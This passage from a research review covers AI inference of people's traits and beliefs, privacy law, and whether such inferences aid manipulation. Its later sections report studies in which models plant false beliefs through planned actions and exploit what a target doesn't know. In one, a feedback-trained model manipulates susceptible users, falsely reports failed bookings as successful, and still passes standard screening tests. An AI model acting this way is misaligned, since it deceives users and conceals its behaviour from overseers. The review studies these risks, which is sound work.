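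Most research on unwanted inference concerns traits such as age, health or religion. These usually last for years and leave many traces, while a belief about where the keys are may last only seconds. A system's success at inferring traits is therefore poor evidence that it can infer what someone knows or believes about the world.

### Traits inferred from writing and chat histories

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual attack, in which an attacker puts a person's texts into a prompt that asks a language model for attributes such as age, location and gender. Researchers score the answers against the person's true attributes. The attacker can use an existing model, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, warns that this makes sophisticated surveillance widely available. Only 5.8 percent of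 the published research the paper reviewed dealt with this kind of inference.

In the best-known measurement, Staab and colleagues (2024) tested models on the profiles of real Reddit users. The best model's first guess about traits such as location and income was right up to 85 percent of the time. Human readers supplied the correct answers, so the score covers only traits that people could also work out.

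Huang and colleagues studied what an assistant's messages reveal about its user. They invented ten users and gave five language models 27 statements about each user's life. They then added three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as having gout, being Muslim or being in financial distress, and had each model answer a routine message about travel, meals or scheduling. Another language model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the user's private attributes.

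The table shows how often the replies stated the sensitive fact outright and how often the guesser inferred it. Huang and colleagues excluded tasks that required the fact. They took the share of correct guesses and subtracted the share the guesser got right when the model had never seen the sensitive records.

| Model | Stated, ordinary instructions | Inferred, ordinary instructions | Stated, told not to overshare | Inferred, told not to overshare |
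|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

A check for explicit statements would have found no disclosures by GPT-6.1 Sol in the fourth column, but its replies indirectly revealed the fact in a quarter of cases. Typical clues were requests for low-sodium food or for a return before sundown on Friday. Removing the name of the condition from the model's records did not change this rate, so filtering out sensitive words would not solve the problem.

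These figures probably overstate the risk from a single message. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact, and the guesser was told to look for private attributes, unlike a busy hotel clerk. But a colleague who reads many messages from the same assistant would collect more clues.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories, and a language model drew conclusions about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each participant rated about twelve conclusions. They chose half themselves, and the system chose the other half for being especially sensitive.

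Participants rated 77 percent of the 215 inferences as accurate. The study did not compare the inferences with generic statements, which people often accept as descriptions of themselves, so this figure may overstate the system's accuracy. The categories cover what people are like and what they want, but not what they know or believe about the world.

Participants were uncomfortable much more often with inferences they considered inaccurate (22 of roughly 34) than with those they considered accurate (15 of 166). One participant had pasted a job advertisement into the chat, and the system treated details from it as facts about that participant. Another participant objected to a correct inference about legal records related to gender identity.

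### Knowledge inferred from typing, conversation and reading

Four other studies of real people come closer to what a person knows:

- Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, estimated students' expertise in the subject of each question they typed to a chatbot.
- Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, estimated how much people knew about products such as laptops and bicycles from their conversations with a shopping assistant.
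- Meiri, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu?*, used eye movements to infer whether someone had read a text before.
- Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *LEXIC*, used eye movements to predict whether a reader would answer a comprehension question correctly.

| Study | Evidence | Reference standard | Result | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1,270 questions from 40 students | Self-rating on five levels | Wrong by 0.40 levels on average | 0.95 levels, always answering "novice" |
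| Kostric and colleagues | 515 conversations | Factual test, divided into three levels | 21–52% correct | About 60%, always answering "intermediate" |
| Meiri and colleagues | Eye movements of 180 readers | Whether the experimenters had shown the text before | 70% correct | 67%, using reading speed alone |
| Lee and colleagues | Eye movements of 180 readers | Answer to a question about the text | AUC of 0.53 for new texts, 0.55 for new readers | 0.50, guessing |

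Park and colleagues' lowest baseline was random guessing, which is wrong by 1.6 levels on average. But the students rated themselves as novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so always answering "novice" would be wrong by only 0.95 levels. That is more accurate than all four earlier methods in the comparison, the best of which was wrong by 1.16.

ExPerT did considerably better than the rule, but it had the advantage of seeing ten other questions from the same student, along with the student's own ratings, for each prediction. The wording of a question was more informative than the typing. The average error was 0.49 when the system used only the wording and 0.79 when it used only the typing. Typing did help in some cases, such as when a computer science student asked the chatbot to "tell me everything" about two scheduling methods. The wording looked like a novice's, but the student typed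 the technical terms quickly and without corrections, and ExPerT correctly predicted "expert".

Kostric and colleagues found that such self-ratings can be misleading. Their participants had to find the product that fitted a story. Self-described novices succeeded 44 percent of the time and self-described experts 36 percent. When the researchers classified people by a factual test instead, the experts did slightly better than the novices. ExPerT may therefore have learned how confident students were, which depends only partly on how much they knew.

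Kostric and colleagues used test scores as a firmer standard, but none of their models did well. The researchers defined novices as the bottom fifth of scores and experts as the top fifth, which leaves about 60 percent in the middle. The best model was right less often than if it had put everyone in the middle group. People with high scores did mention more technical features, about nine per conversation compared with seven, and earlier research on web searches also found that experts use more technical terms. This difference was apparently too small to classify individuals reliably. The language models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, are much weaker than current ones, which might do better.

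Meiri and colleagues could check their inferences most reliably because they knew which articles each person had already read. But eye movements improved on reading speed alone by only three percentage points, and a website can estimate reading speed without an eye tracker. People also read both versions in one session, so the study does not show whether the method would work a month later.

Lee and colleagues' result is barely above chance. Published models that also process the text with a language model reached 0.56 to 0.63 on the same data.

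### Gaze data from headsets

Laboratory researchers have used gaze to detect whether people recognize faces and objects, but most evidence about headsets concerns traits. *VR ProfiLens* (2026) recorded body, face, eye and hand data from people using ten popular virtual-reality apps, and showed that these data can be used to infer personal attributes. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) cites research linking eye movements to sexual preference, body mass index, health and mental effort. Of these, only mental effort is a passing state of mind, and it does not reveal what someone is thinking about.

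Much of this research recorded gaze outside virtual reality. *EyeSpy* (2026) reviews such studies and argues that their findings carry over to headsets because attention guides the eyes in the same way. This is plausible for the general risk, but it does not justify applying the same accuracy figures to headsets. Meiri and colleagues, for example, used a laboratory tracker that takes 1,000 measurements a second, which they note ordinary users generally don't have.

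### What an always-on assistant keeps

To keep track of a person's false beliefs, an assistant needs a record of what the person has seen and done. Coco, the assistant that Shao and colleagues tested, builds such a record by taking frequent screenshots and matching them with mouse and keyboard actions. For each period, it writes a summary of what the user did, a guess at their immediate goal and a reason for offering or withholding help.

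Coco stores these notes with timestamps. It periodically combines them into broader statements about the user, each linked to the notes that support it, and revises the statements when it gets new evidence. It also keeps examples of its past decisions, corrected based on the user's reactions, to train itself.

Smart glasses can also collect data about the physical world. Yang and colleagues built a system that continuously records signals that take little power to collect, such as location and movement, and uses the camera more when these suggest that something relevant is happening. This saves battery power and reduces the number of images. But when they lowered the camera's sampling rate while users were moving through changing surroundings, the system missed more of the moments when users needed help. Cameras on glasses also record bystanders, who have not agreed to help train an assistant.

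### Protections and how well researchers have tested them

*On-device processing* keeps raw data away from the company that supplies the software. Shao and colleagues showed this is practical by running Coco's observer on a single high-end graphics card during their week-long trial. Lee and colleagues' reading model needs only 166 kilobytes. Neither study tested whether private information could still leak. To help the user, Coco sends part of its memory to a second agent, and if that agent runs on a company's servers, the information leaves the computer. Local processing also offers little protection against an employer or partner who has access to the device.

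*Minimization* means collecting or using only what a task requires. Huang and colleagues' instruction not to overshare is a simple version. It reduced leaks, and the models still completed 90 to 96 percent of tasks. They also suggest, but did not test, withholding irrelevant memories from the model or having a second model remove clues from each reply. The assistant can also phrase a request more discreetly, for example by asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine.

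Protecting gaze data by *adding noise* is difficult. Differential privacy, the best-known method, adds enough randomness that no single record has much effect on the result. According to *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, standard forms of differential privacy are vulnerable when data points are correlated, as successive eye positions are. Another method the paper describes hid people's identity and gender but deliberately preserved the information needed to classify their expertise, which is evidence of what they know.

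*Restricting access* to an eye tracker may not be enough either. Some headsets save computing power by drawing in full detail only the area the wearer is looking at. *EyeSpy* shows that this technique, called foveated rendering, can reveal where the wearer is looking even to an app that can't read the eye tracker.

Deletion has to cover conclusions as well as the data behind them. If a user deletes a conversation about an illness, the inferred statement "probably has a chronic condition" may remain. Coco links statements to their evidence, which could help a program find what else to delete. Shao and colleagues recommend that users be able to inspect, correct and reset what the assistant has learned, but they did not test deletion. Removing information that has already changed the model through training would be harder still.

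*Showing people the inferences* is the protection that Monteiro and colleagues tested most directly. Participants' average ratings were 4.3 out of 5 for "interested" and 1.7 for "upset", but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They most disliked inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Some wanted to correct mistakes, and one complained that the system had inferred a habit from a single request. Others accepted an inference but wanted to limit who could use it. The study measured these reactions in one session and did not test whether such controls would reduce harm.

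### What the law covers

The main legal texts date from 2016 to 2025, and legislators are still revising some of them. Most were written with traits, emotions or brain recordings in mind, so they apply unevenly to beliefs inferred from ordinary behavior.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, has the broadest reach. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the answers reflected his knowledge and the comments were an opinion about him. He could not use his right to correct inaccurate data to change his wrong answers, because they accurately showed what he knew during the exam.

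By the same reasoning, the GDPR should cover a company's record that a particular user believes the stove is off, even if the company only inferred that belief. The company needs a legal ground for processing this information, though not necessarily consent. Stricter rules apply to data that reveal health, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things. In 2022, in a case about public officials in Lithuania, the court held that these rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. The diabetic traveler's requests could therefore count as health data, while a belief about the stove gets only the ordinary protection.

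The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same rule might apply to inferring a job applicant's level of expertise if the result largely determined who got the job.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include how a person types but not what they write. An employer therefore may not infer frustration from typing rhythm, but the ban does not stop them from inferring expertise, because expertise is not an emotion. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer religious or philosophical beliefs, but that ban does not cover everyday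 beliefs about the world. The Act classifies AI that evaluates learning outcomes in education as high-risk. Schools may use such systems, but providers must meet requirements such as human oversight once those duties take effect.

State laws on neural data in the United States mostly leave out behavior. Colorado's 2024 law covers measurements of the nervous system, but only those used or intended for identification. California's 2024 law covers neural data that are "not inferred from nonneural information". Montana's 2025 law excludes physical effects of brain activity, such as pupil dilation and movement. None of these provisions would cover a belief inferred from where someone walks or looks.

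California's general privacy law defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's attitudes, intelligence or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see such inferences, even if the business generated them itself. An estimate of someone's expertise would probably qualify, but an inference about a momentary belief might not if it never becomes part of a profile.

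UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, is broader than the neural-data laws. It covers brain recordings and other data, such as eye movements, that allow inferences about mental states. It could therefore cover some beliefs inferred from behavior, but it is not legally binding.

### Whether the rules should be stricter

One argument for stricter rules is that people can't meaningfully agree to inferences they don't foresee. For example, someone who agrees to let an assistant read their email may not realize they are also letting it estimate their competence. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that users struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from their writing. In their own study, 15 of the 18 participants were troubled by how the system could have reached a conclusion.

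Rules based on the type of data also leave gaps. A neural-data law may apply if an employer learns from a brain recording that a worker doesn't understand a safety procedure, but it probably won't if the employer learns this from typing and mouse movements, even though the consequences for the worker are the same. Companies can already collect typing and mouse data, as Meta did when it recorded its employees.

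The main argument against a broad ban on inferring beliefs from behavior is that it would prohibit useful systems, such as tutoring systems that track what pupils know and cars that track what drivers have noticed. Requiring consent for every inference would be impractical, since a driver can't approve each one while driving.

The inaccuracy of current systems is a weak argument against regulation. They are often bad at inferring knowledge, as the results for product knowledge and reading comprehension show, but employers and insurers can still act on inaccurate inferences, and the people affected may have no way to find out. A right to see inferences would help, but its drawback is that a system that now makes a fleeting estimate would have to store it in a form people can read.

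Limiting who may use an inference, and for what, would avoid some of these problems. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 18 regular ChatGPT users gave average comfort ratings of 3.8 out of 5 for use by the AI platform, 2.6 for use by advertisers and 2.3 for use by outside services that act on the user's behalf. Such a small, selective sample can't represent the public, but lawmakers could sensibly make the same distinction. A tutoring company could then choose the next question based on an estimate of what a pupil knows, but could not sell that estimate to a future employer.

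## Manipulation: whether knowing a person's beliefs helps to mislead them

Someone who wants to mislead a person can also use an estimate of what that person believes. Suppose the owner of the Lebanese truck meets the hungry student at his office door and works out that he is hoping for Mexican food. She could correct his mistake by telling him that the Mexican truck is away today, or she could argue that her food is better than the Korean food nearby. She could also mislead him by saying, truthfully, that there is a truck behind the building, knowing he will assume it is the Mexican one and hoping he will buy from her once he has walked there.

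*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. The owner's argument about her food is open persuasion, because it can work even if the student knows what she is doing. Her remark about the truck is manipulation, which here means influencing people by exploiting their false beliefs, ignorance or weaknesses in a way that would usually fail if they understood it. Manipulation doesn't require a lie. The boundary is sometimes unclear. For example, a lawyer who leaves out the other side's best evidence also exploits the jury's ignorance, but the jury expects this.

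*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people then change their beliefs or behavior. Most persuasion experiments measure only the change, so a large effect is not by itself evidence of manipulation, since people may have heard a good argument or a correction. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans and found that a short conversation with ChatGPT reduced their belief in an economic misconception they held. A warning that the model was biased against their party made this reduction 28 percent smaller.

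### Choosing actions for the beliefs they produce

An agent capable of inverse planning can also choose an action for the conclusion that an observer will draw from it. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, call this inverse inverse planning. In its simplest form, the agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

P(m | a)

where *m* is what the agent wants the observer to infer. In the keys example, the woman's walk to the shelf raised the observer's probability that she expected to find the keys there from 33 to 78 percent. If she knows they are in the drawer and wants to keep them from the observer, she can make the same walk as a decoy. An observer who uses Baker and colleagues' model will fall for it, because that model assumes she isn't thinking about observers.

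The same calculation works for true statements. A speaker can simulate what a listener would believe after each possible remark and pick the one with the most useful result. The drone assistant that Das and colleagues tested did this to help people, by choosing the alerts they were most likely to understand.

Chandra and colleagues applied the method to animations of a robot and a cube of cheese in a kitchen. The cheese's goal is to reach a colored tile, but it is weak, and the robot can push it. Their program simulates a viewer who uses inverse planning to judge the robot's intentions. To depict helping, the program searches for the animation that keeps the probability this viewer assigns to "helping" as high as possible throughout. The researchers showed 98 people these animations and others in which the robot simply pursued its goals. The table gives the share of viewers who recognized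 the intended relationship.

| Robot's attitude to the cheese | Animation planned for the viewer | Robot simply pursues its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 75% |

The comparison gives the new method an advantage because the program could choose where the characters started and which of the cheese's attempts to move succeeded. The ordinary animations began in random positions, where a helpful robot often had nothing to do.

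A second experiment tested whether movement could create a false belief. A lamp-like figure pulls a box uphill, and the program adjusts the figure's movements to make a light box seem heavy. Without this pretense, 35 viewers picked the heavier of two boxes 97 percent of the time. They judged the pretending figure's box heavier than another box of the same weight 96 percent of the time, and heavier than a box that weighed five times as much 69 percent of the time. The viewers hadn't been told that a figure might be pretending, and might have been harder to fool if they had known.

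The true weights were known exactly, so this is good evidence that a program can plan movements that mislead people. However, the program needed only a general model of how viewers draw conclusions and had no information about any particular viewer.

### Planning what to reveal

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game that tests whether a persuader can use a particular target's beliefs. The game has three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know four of the effects and initially prefers C. It will switch to A if it learns two particular ones, but will choose B if it learns all four.

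Suppose the target values safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader might win by revealing that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, but would lose by adding that B improves both speed and trust. The persuader cannot lie, so it has to exploit what the target doesn't know to win.

In the original version, the target is a program that truthfully reports its knowledge and preferences if asked, but volunteers nothing and ignores every other kind of appeal. In some games the persuader can see this information, and in others has to ask for it. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win at most about 7.5 percent of games.

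When the game displayed this information, OpenAI's model o1-preview won 78 percent of the time and human players won 22 percent. When the game hid it, human players won 29 percent of the time, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than chance. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with human targets. The table shows how often persuaders won.

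| Target | Human persuader, information hidden | Human persuader, information shown | o3, information hidden | o3, information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People playing assigned preferences | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 could use the target's beliefs when it had them but was not effective at finding them out. In the hidden games, human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts on average, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. A persuader needs to reveal only two facts to win.

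Against people playing assigned preferences, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won about half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of games, so the model must have won mostly for reasons other than careful selection of facts, such as its rhetoric or people being more cooperative than the program. Winning did not always mean misleading the target, since A was sometimes better for them than C, and people almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information.

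The jump from 43 to 94 percent in the last row suggests that knowing people's preferences can help a great deal, but it rests on only 41 games. The difference is also not significant if the analysis includes games that the researchers excluded because the target's first choice didn't fit their stated preferences. Moore and colleagues point out that poor planning, poor memory or a poor grasp of other minds could explain o3's failure against the program. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do much better.

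### Persuasion with personal information

Larger experiments have tested whether personal information makes ordinary arguments more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person, on topics such as school uniforms. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. An opponent might guess some of a participant's beliefs from these facts, but only political affiliation is close to a direct statement of belief.

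Participants' odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with personal information about them than against a human without it. The odds were 22 percent higher against GPT-4 without the information than against the same human baseline, but this difference was not statistically significant. The information did not help human opponents.

The 81 percent figure reflects both the switch from a person to GPT-4 and the addition of personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without that information isolates the information's effect. The original article reported that this difference was significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49 percent increase in the odds of reaching a given level of agreement, with a plausible range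 from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase. If 40 percent of people would reach that level without personalization, about 50 percent would reach it with personalization, but anything from 39 to 60 percent is plausible. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the 81 percent as the effect of personalization.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, obtained a much more precise estimate from 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They personalized the models' arguments in three ways:

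- They put the person's initial opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, in the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included such statements along with demographic and political details.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalization moved people 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale, and no personalization method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. A typical conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved people.

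Salvi and colleagues' corrected result does not contradict this. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so their study could easily have missed an effect of this size or overestimated it.

The 0.43 points may understate how much it helps to know someone's views, because the models without personal information also talked with people for about seven turns, during which people could explain what they thought. The experiment therefore measured only the benefit of having the information in advance. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to what people said, and some from having room for more arguments.

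*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, gives an example of a model adapting its argument to the person it is trying to persuade. After a client complains that protests block traffic and bother friends, the model stops discussing abstract principles and explains what protests achieve in practice, and the client reconsiders. The example is a selected success, so it does not show how often models adapt well.

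Other studies have also found small or inconsistent benefits from personalization. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive but that tailoring them to people's demographic attributes did not help. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stressed that this result came from one model and one way of prompting it, and did not show that personalization can't work. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a persuader who relies on poor inferences may be better off not personalizing.

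Averages can also hide differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to report their belief after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their minds, while the rest moved substantially early on and then partly drifted back. The researchers also built a simulated target that updates a network of related beliefs after each message. A persuader could use such a simulation to test arguments in advance, applying inverse inverse planning to opinions. Another language model rated the simulated conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), but this does not show that the simulation can predict a particular person's reactions.

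Generic persuasion can also mislead people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The inaccuracy was apparently a side effect of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

### Using signals that people did not choose to share

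In nearly all these experiments, people supplied the information themselves. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead used sensors in a virtual-reality headset. Each of 24 people had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of these, the model received data on changes in the person's heart rate and pupil size. The participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

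Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all conversations with a clear direction, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the data and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points. However, the disclosure always came at the halfway point, so fatigue or practice could also explain the change.

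The model received the data and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, while the comparison version received neither. The instructions alone may therefore have made the model more persuasive, perhaps by making it ask fewer questions. Giving the model another person's signals with the same instructions would test this. Even if the signals did help, they were heart rate and pupil size, which indicate arousal rather than beliefs.

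### Learning whom to mislead

A model can also learn to treat people differently without anyone telling it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. Each round of training used the model's conversations with many users to make replies like the best-rated ones more likely and those like the worst-rated less likely.

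In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. Most rated sound advice highly, but some preferred encouragement of their harmful behavior. Even when only 2 percent had this preference, the model learned to encourage them while still advising the others appropriately. In one example, a trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for gambling.

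User profiles in the model's memory described some people as, for example, easily convinced by the therapist, so the model did not have to work out who was susceptible. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other clues. When favorite color was the only difference between susceptible users and others, the model learned to use it. In another version, all users began with the same kinds of profile and message, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with others.

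Half the users in that version were susceptible. If only 2 percent had been, and the model had behaved the same way, about 93 percent of its harmful conversations would have been with users who disliked such replies. Their poor ratings would probably have made it more cautious. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to infer susceptibility from conversation, but not that it can learn to identify a rare group this way.

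The model also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, which they could not see, and it often did so. After the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. All the users were simulated, and real people might not reward such behavior as consistently.

### How short the step from inference to harm is

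None of these systems inferred what a real person believed from how they moved, looked or chose. Seven of the projects (counting the MindGames studies as one) varied what a system knew about an individual. Researchers supplied the personal information directly in four of them: Salvi and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues, the microtargeting study and the donation study. The MindGames studies either showed the persuader the target's beliefs or let the persuader ask about them. Wei and colleagues' system received bodily signals, and Williams and colleagues' model inferred susceptibility from conversation in only some versions.

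One argument for concern is that a system that tracks false beliefs to correct them already has most of what it needs to exploit them. MindClaw, the household helper described earlier, lists where each person thinks things are. With a different objective, it could use the same list to decide which mistakes to leave uncorrected. Two results support this argument. In the animation experiment, Chandra and colleagues only had to add a search to an existing inverse-planning model. In the other, o3's success rate against the program rose from 6 to 65 percent when o3 could see the target's beliefs.

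One objection is that generic persuasion works nearly as well as persuasion based on a person's beliefs, so access to those beliefs adds little danger. Hackenburg and colleagues' result of 0.43 points supports this for opinions on public issues, where the same facts can sway many people. The objection is less convincing for deceptions that depend on a specific mistake. For example, telling the student about a truck behind the building misleads him only because he is hoping for one that isn't there.

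The MindGames program responds only to facts that bear on its beliefs and preferences, so results from it probably overestimate how much knowing them helps. Results from political conversations probably underestimate this, because people can be persuaded in many other ways. An experiment could test specific deceptions by giving a system the beliefs inferred from a person's behavior, the person's actual beliefs, or another person's beliefs, and then measuring how often people end up believing something false.

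Measures of average persuasion also miss how much targeting helps a manipulator avoid detection. A generic deception reaches everyone, including people who will recognize it and complain. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible behaved well with nearly all the others, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.
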